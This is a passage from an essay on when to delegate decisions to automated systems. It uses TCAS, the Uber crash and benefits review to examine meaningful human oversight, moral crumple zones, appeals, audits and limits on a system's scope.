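The rule gives TCAS authority over a single manoeuvre that usually lasts less than a minute, but not over the destination, the route or the airline's timetable. This is an extreme example of limited delegation, which can be rational even if the system is much less aligned than universal delegation would require.

Everyone involved also wants to keep the aircraft apart. Engineers can express that goal in feet and seconds, and they tested the system's logic on a very large number of simulated encounters. After a near miss, investigators can use recordings to check what the system instructed, what the pilots did and whether the aircraft came too close.

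People also keep control of the rules. Pilots obey TCAS during an encounter that lasts a few seconds, but people outside the cockpit can spend years deciding whether pilots should obey it. After Überlingen, engineers changed TCAS to reverse its instructions more reliably when one aircraft did not comply, and European regulators required airlines to install the new version by December 2015.

Some economic decisions come close to meeting these conditions. Blocking a stolen card within a second is a narrow task, the bank has plenty of past cases to test the software on, and a customer can quickly reverse a mistaken block. Requiring an employee to approve each block would mostly give thieves more time to use the card.

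Decisions about dismissals, benefits or public spending fit much less well. An employer can't easily test whether a system dismisses the right people, because nobody sees how the dismissed workers would have performed if they had stayed. A government choosing between higher pensions and shorter hospital waiting lists has no agreed measure of success, because people who understand the facts still disagree about which matters more. It also can't test its budget by running a million simulations of the country. An AI system that advises on the rules for AI, or on who should audit it, also has a scope that no collision-avoidance system had.

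Besides accuracy, another reason to have people make political decisions is that voters can remove a minister who decides badly. If the minister has to obey an AI system that decides slightly better on average, voters lose that power unless they can replace the system or change its goals. The pooled experiments and the trials with doctors measure only whether the answers were correct, not the value of this power.

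### Blame without control

A law can require a human decision without giving the person the means to make one. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) describe automated systems that have people present to tick a box but were not designed to respond to their judgement. They think this gives an automated process only the appearance of human oversight.

Suppose a benefits officer has to review 300 of a system's proposals in an eight-hour day, which gives her 96 seconds for each. Each time she rejects one, she must spend ten minutes writing down her reasons. If she rejects 30, she will have only 40 seconds for each of the other 270, and her manager will notice that she is behind. If she wrongly approves a proposal, she shares the mistake with the system and everyone who trusted it, but if she wrongly rejects one, the mistake is hers alone. She might therefore approve nearly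 everything even if she has no automation bias.

When a proposal does serious harm, however, her signature is on it. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a highly automated system, the human operator may absorb the blame, protecting the technology and the company behind it.

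In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and relied on a safety driver to intervene. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly at fault, because investigators found that she had been watching her phone. But they also blamed Uber for failing to guard against such inattention, which is predictable in someone whose only task is to watch a machine that rarely needs help.

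The controller at Überlingen had little say over the conditions he worked in. In 2004 he was killed by a man whose wife and two children had died in the collision. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four other employees of the air traffic company of negligent homicide.

California's law could create similar positions in personnel departments. An employer that relies primarily on a system to dismiss an employee must tell the employee in writing that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the system's output, and must provide a human contact. But the law does not specify how long the review should take, what training the reviewer needs, or how often reviewers should be expected to disagree with the system. A well-run company can use the review to catch mistakes, but a careless one can send the notice without properly checking the decision.

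### Appeals, audits and limits on scope

Manheim and Homewood separate two tasks that people often confuse under the name "human oversight". *Control* prevents failures before or during a system's operation, by limiting what the system can do or having someone step in. *Oversight* mostly detects and repairs failures afterwards, or sets the policies under which the system runs. A person who approves each decision is supposed to exercise control, but can do so only if she understands the system, has time to judge and can recognise a failure. If she can't exercise control, Manheim and Homewood think the organisation should say so openly and ask whether meaningful supervision is possible at all.

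Appeals use reviewers' time better because the people affected have information that the system lacks. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 500 wrong, and an agency has 500 hours to check them. If officials spend three minutes on every decision and catch a fifth of the errors, they correct 100. If they review only appeals, and 1,000 people appeal, they can spend half an hour on each. Suppose 300 of those people were wronged, and careful review catches four-fifths of the errors in their cases. Officials then correct 240 errors, but the other 200 people who were wronged never appeal, so their decisions go uncorrected.

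The UK's law relies heavily on this kind of remedy. It should work for a confident applicant who receives a clear explanation and can wait, but it works badly for people who don't understand the letter or who lose their home before an official reads their appeal. An appeal body also needs the power to change the rule behind a decision, as the Robodebt appeals showed.

Audits can find errors that nobody appeals against. An auditor could run a blind comparison, like the one that could test the UAE's Cabinet AI Advisor, or insert cases with known errors into the reviewers' normal work. If reviewers passed 90% of the planted errors, the audit would show that their approval meant little. An auditor who depended on the AI system under audit for her evidence would find much less.

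Limits on a system's scope work even when nobody is paying attention. Manheim and Homewood point out that engineers can program strict limits into a system with a narrow task, so that it cannot exceed them even when it runs too fast for people to follow. An employer could let software send a reminder about lateness but block it from starting a dismissal. Such limits are harder to write for broader tasks, because someone has to foresee the situations where they should apply.

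Many people seem to want this kind of arrangement. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each considered nine tasks from different parts of life, and they were more willing to automate travel and communication than mental health, physical health or professional work. In their written answers, many were happy for AI to do much of a task if a person kept oversight or the final say. Participants in the study by Park and colleagues showed a similar reluctance, declining all three advisers 12% of the time when they only had to consult one, but 38% of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf.

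These answers are about imagined tasks, and people may behave differently when an agent saves them an hour a day. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, as did those who expected to save money. Experience with AI may have made people more willing to automate, or willing people may have tried it first. If experience was the cause, the public may become less cautious as agents become more common, which would weaken limits that depend on individual choice.

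A legal limit would last longer, as long as it gave people enough time to do what it required. An agency with 500 hours of staff time could spend them on the 250 decisions that would be hardest to undo, such as evicting someone or revoking a residence permit. Officials would then have two hours per case, enough to read the file, call the person affected and reach a view before seeing the system's proposal.
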